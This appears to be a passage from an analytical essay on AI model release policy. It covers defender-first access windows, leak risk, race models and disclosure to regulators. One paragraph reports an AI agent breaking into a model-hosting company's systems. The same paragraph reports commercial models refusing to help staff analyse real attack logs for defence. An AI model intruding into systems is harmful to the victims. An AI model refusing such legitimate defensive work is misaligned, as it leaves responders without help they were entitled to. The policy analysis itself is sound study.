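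Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year waits 1/λ years on average. In his baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43. He then values early access more than late access, using a discount rate of ρ a year. The expected value of a group's access is

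A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

With his baseline ρ of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders get 1.90. Access (A) always rises with the rate of finding substitutes (λ), so restriction favours adversaries exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

This does not mean that developers should publish. Opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, have few ways to obtain a substitute, so a public release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Sophisticated adversaries are also sometimes slower than defenders to find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, they take five years on average and defenders take eight months. At the one-year mark, releasing the model would have added 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability as to the defenders'.

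An incident in July 2026 gives some support to the worry about defenders. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

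The public therefore had no access to the attacking model, while safeguards on the available models delayed the people responding to the attack. Commey warns against reading too much into this. Nobody ran a controlled comparison or measured how often safeguards block legitimate defenders, and the incident does not show that releasing the internal model would have prevented the attack.

### Can defenders act in time?

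A defender-first window is useful only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey gives the probability as

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

where m is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and t is the length of the window in years. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders finish first if both sides have unlimited time. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

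In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5), adversaries need three months (s = 4), and the window lasts one year. The defenders' chance of success is about 0.11. Even an unlimited window would raise it only to 1/9 (about 0.111), because adversaries usually finish first.

A more hopeful example uses his baseline deployment rate of 2.5, at which defenders take just under five months on average. It assumes that adversaries take nine months (s = 1.33), the midpoint of Anthropic's June 2026 estimate of when other companies would match Mythos Preview.

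| Window | m = 0.5, s = 4 | m = 2.5, s = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Six months | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| One year | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Helping defenders work faster can do more than giving them extra time. In the second example, doubling the window from six months to a year raises the chance of success from 0.56 to 0.64. Doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 0.76. Funding people who check reports and test patches may therefore protect more software than a longer embargo.

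Volunteer programmers are probably much slower than the defenders in this example. By early November 2026 they had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to its public ledger. If they went on to fix 8 per cent a year, their chance of beating the nine-month adversary would be about 6 per cent, however long the window lasted. This estimate is pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and the ledger misses some fixes, but it shows that a head start helps defenders little if they lack the staff to use it.

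The formula also leaves out patches that don't work and users who are slow to install them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) includes a further danger, which is that once a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. A defender who finishes first may therefore make the attacker's work easier.

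### Which policy does best?

Commey scores each of four policies a developer might choose by its benefits minus its harms, including the lasting harm from weights that nobody can take back. All his baseline scores are negative, so the one closest to zero is best. He also compares the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions and counts how often each scores best.

| Policy | Where it tends to do best | Baseline score | Share of combinations won |
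|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe misuse, slow adversaries | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | Fairly high misuse, valuable public access | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate open weights with few restrictions | Very low misuse | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the policies compete and did not estimate them from data, so the last column does not give the probability that each policy is right. Controlled access won 7.7 per cent of the combinations when he narrowed the ranges and 32.3 per cent when he widened them. His best baseline window lasts 1.72 years, but he capped windows at two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation.

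The ranking depends at least as much on the benefits of access and the harm from rare disasters as on how fast adversaries find substitutes. Two people who agree about how quickly China or a criminal group will match a model could therefore still reasonably disagree about whether to release it.

Landolt and colleagues are more confident in the value of giving defenders access first. In their model, a laboratory decides when a defender and an attacker each get a new AI system, and the two then race to repair or exploit the same flaws. The defender has more to do, since it must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it. If both get the system at the same time, the attacker keeps the advantage of a shorter task. If neither gets it, the defender gains nothing. Giving it to the defender first provides a head start that can offset the attacker's advantage.

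The two models differ mainly in what the attacker can do during the window. Landolt and colleagues assume the attacker stays one generation behind until the public release, while Commey assumes the attacker can find a substitute at any time. Commey's assumption seems more realistic for an AI model that several companies are close to matching. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models, which is weaker evidence than records of real attacks and repairs.

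### Every recipient can leak

Commey leaves out the risk that the chosen defenders will leak, which grows with their number, as it did for Project Glasswing. If each recipient independently leaks at a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 39 per cent with 50 recipients and 86 per cent with 200. Real recipients are not independent, because many use the same contractors and software.

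A leak matters most if it reaches an adversary. In the Mythos Preview incident, the outsiders apparently just wanted to try the model. If we assume instead that every leak gives an adversary what it needs, then leaks are one more route to a substitute, and Commey's method adds the rates of separate routes together. On that assumption, s rises from 1.33 to 1.83 with 50 recipients and to 3.33 with 200.

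| Recipients | Chance that any one of them acts in time, six-month window | Expected number that act in time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | About 26 |
| 200 | 0.41 | About 81 |

When the group with early access is larger, each member is less likely to be ready before the adversary attacks, but about three times as many organisations are still protected. People outside the group are worse off because they have no early access and the attack comes sooner. This is a decent argument for Anthropic's June expansion to power and water suppliers, whose failure would hurt people outside the programme, but a weaker one for adding another firm that mainly wants to protect its own products.

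### Laws, unions and regulators as defenders

The same arithmetic can apply to corporate exploitation. The adversary is a firm that would use the technology in ways that harm the public, and the defender is a legislature, regulator or union that could set terms for its use. Suppose that a legislature needs five years on average to pass a law, and the firm needs two years to develop the technology without the holder's help. The law would come first only 29 per cent of the time, even if the holder never disclosed the technology. A union that could negotiate terms in one year would come first 67 per cent of the time.

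These figures are only illustrations, but they help explain why it made sense for Wiener to choose a union, which can bargain with an employer without waiting for a national majority. Being able to act faster did not help in this case, because the United Automobile Workers never made the plan he wanted.

The comparison fails when the holder tells nobody. Commey's chosen defenders have the technology from the first day, but a legislature that has never heard of it can hardly start work on a law. Its m and its chance of acting in time are both close to zero. Illinois is a partial exception, because the general danger of face scans was already publicly known when it passed its law.

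Regulators and software defenders also need different things. A bank has to run the model to find flaws in its own software, whereas a legislator deciding on rules for face search mostly needs to know what the tool can do, who has it and whom it might harm. The holder can often provide that information without revealing anything a firm could sell. This makes controlled disclosure easier in the corporate case than in the security case, provided the holder is willing to talk.

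Passing a law late is also less disastrous than patching a flaw late. If an attacker steals medical records, fixing the flaw will not make them private again. But a law can restrain a firm that has already begun to exploit a technology. Illinois's law, for example, led Clearview to agree to stop selling to most private businesses. Delay still matters, because people who have already lost jobs or privacy may not get them back.

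In politics, the two speeds affect each other. A scandal can make legislators act faster. A company that gets established first can hire lobbyists and gain customers who depend on it, which makes a law harder to pass. Commey's formula leaves out both effects because it treats the two sides as independent.

Commey also calculates how hard each group will try to find a substitute, and the effort rises with the value of having one. The delay will therefore usually be shorter when firms stand to gain more from a technology.

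Restricting access to a technology cannot delay the company that holds it, which may be the firm most likely to exploit it. Commey notes that controlled access protects the provider's subscription revenue, its customers' dependence and its control of usage data, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company that keeps these profits but does not bear the harm to the defenders it shuts out may restrict a model more than is good for the public. It can also release one too freely, for example to weaken a competitor's product, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

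### When rivals know how far ahead they are

Disclosed information can also reach competitors, and theorists disagree about whether that makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

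A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of

μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity makes them less careful. A larger μ makes them more careful, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

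The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the safest case is when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. When both capabilities are public, the leading team cuts safety if its rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, a team cuts safety if it thinks it is weak. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private in the first row but safer in the second, so even this model only conditionally supports hiding progress from rivals.

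Real companies also know something about their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of complete ignorance by arguing that nobody in 2013 knew how hard AI would be to build. That defence is much weaker for a company already testing an unreleased model.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop the assumptions that the stronger competitor always wins and that only the winner's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. Revealing capabilities can lead competitors to relax if they learn they are far apart, or to cut safety if they learn they are close. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge except in highly *decisive* races, where a small lead gives a much better chance of winning.

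In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that luck weakens the temptation to cut corners, because a competitor that might lose anyway has less reason to risk an accident for a small advantage. They also point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested in safety. That evidence is weaker now that companies say less about their best AI systems. They warn readers not to rely heavily on any single model, including their own.

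These models treat the race as a single choice, but companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk losing all future profits in a disaster. When the risk is high enough, profit-seeking firms can restrain themselves without a government order.

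Secret internal models make this restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the other firm cannot see the capability. A firm that breaks the understanding can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Joliot had a similar doubt about Szilard's pact.

Learning about a rival sooner does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and each firm learns after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster. But if each firm only partly trusts its rival to be rational, a somewhat shorter delay can lead it to wait for the other to stop first. Learning sooner helps again once the delay is short enough. A government that makes companies report their progress a little sooner might therefore see no improvement, or briefly make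 matters worse.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people react to a visible rival. They paired participants in a game where a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent levels they had planned to compare.

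In a later exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment did not compare visible progress with hidden progress, and people playing for small sums may behave differently from AI companies. But the results suggest that seeing how a rival behaves can make people more reckless or more cautious, depending on what the rival does.

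*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to cause secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder. Companies that fear being overtaken hide their work, and the public then has less opportunity to ask them to slow down.

Some proposals would give sensitive figures only to regulators, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for the computing power that companies use for internal research. Keeping the figures from rivals avoids the danger that Armstrong and colleagues identified, but it also prevents a company from checking that its rival has slowed down. The companies would have to trust the regulator to detect a breach and stop it. According to Fudenberg and Koh, some critics of a coordinated slowdown fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms' profits. If only those firms and the regulator could see the figures,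 smaller competitors and the public would have trouble telling whether the critics were right.
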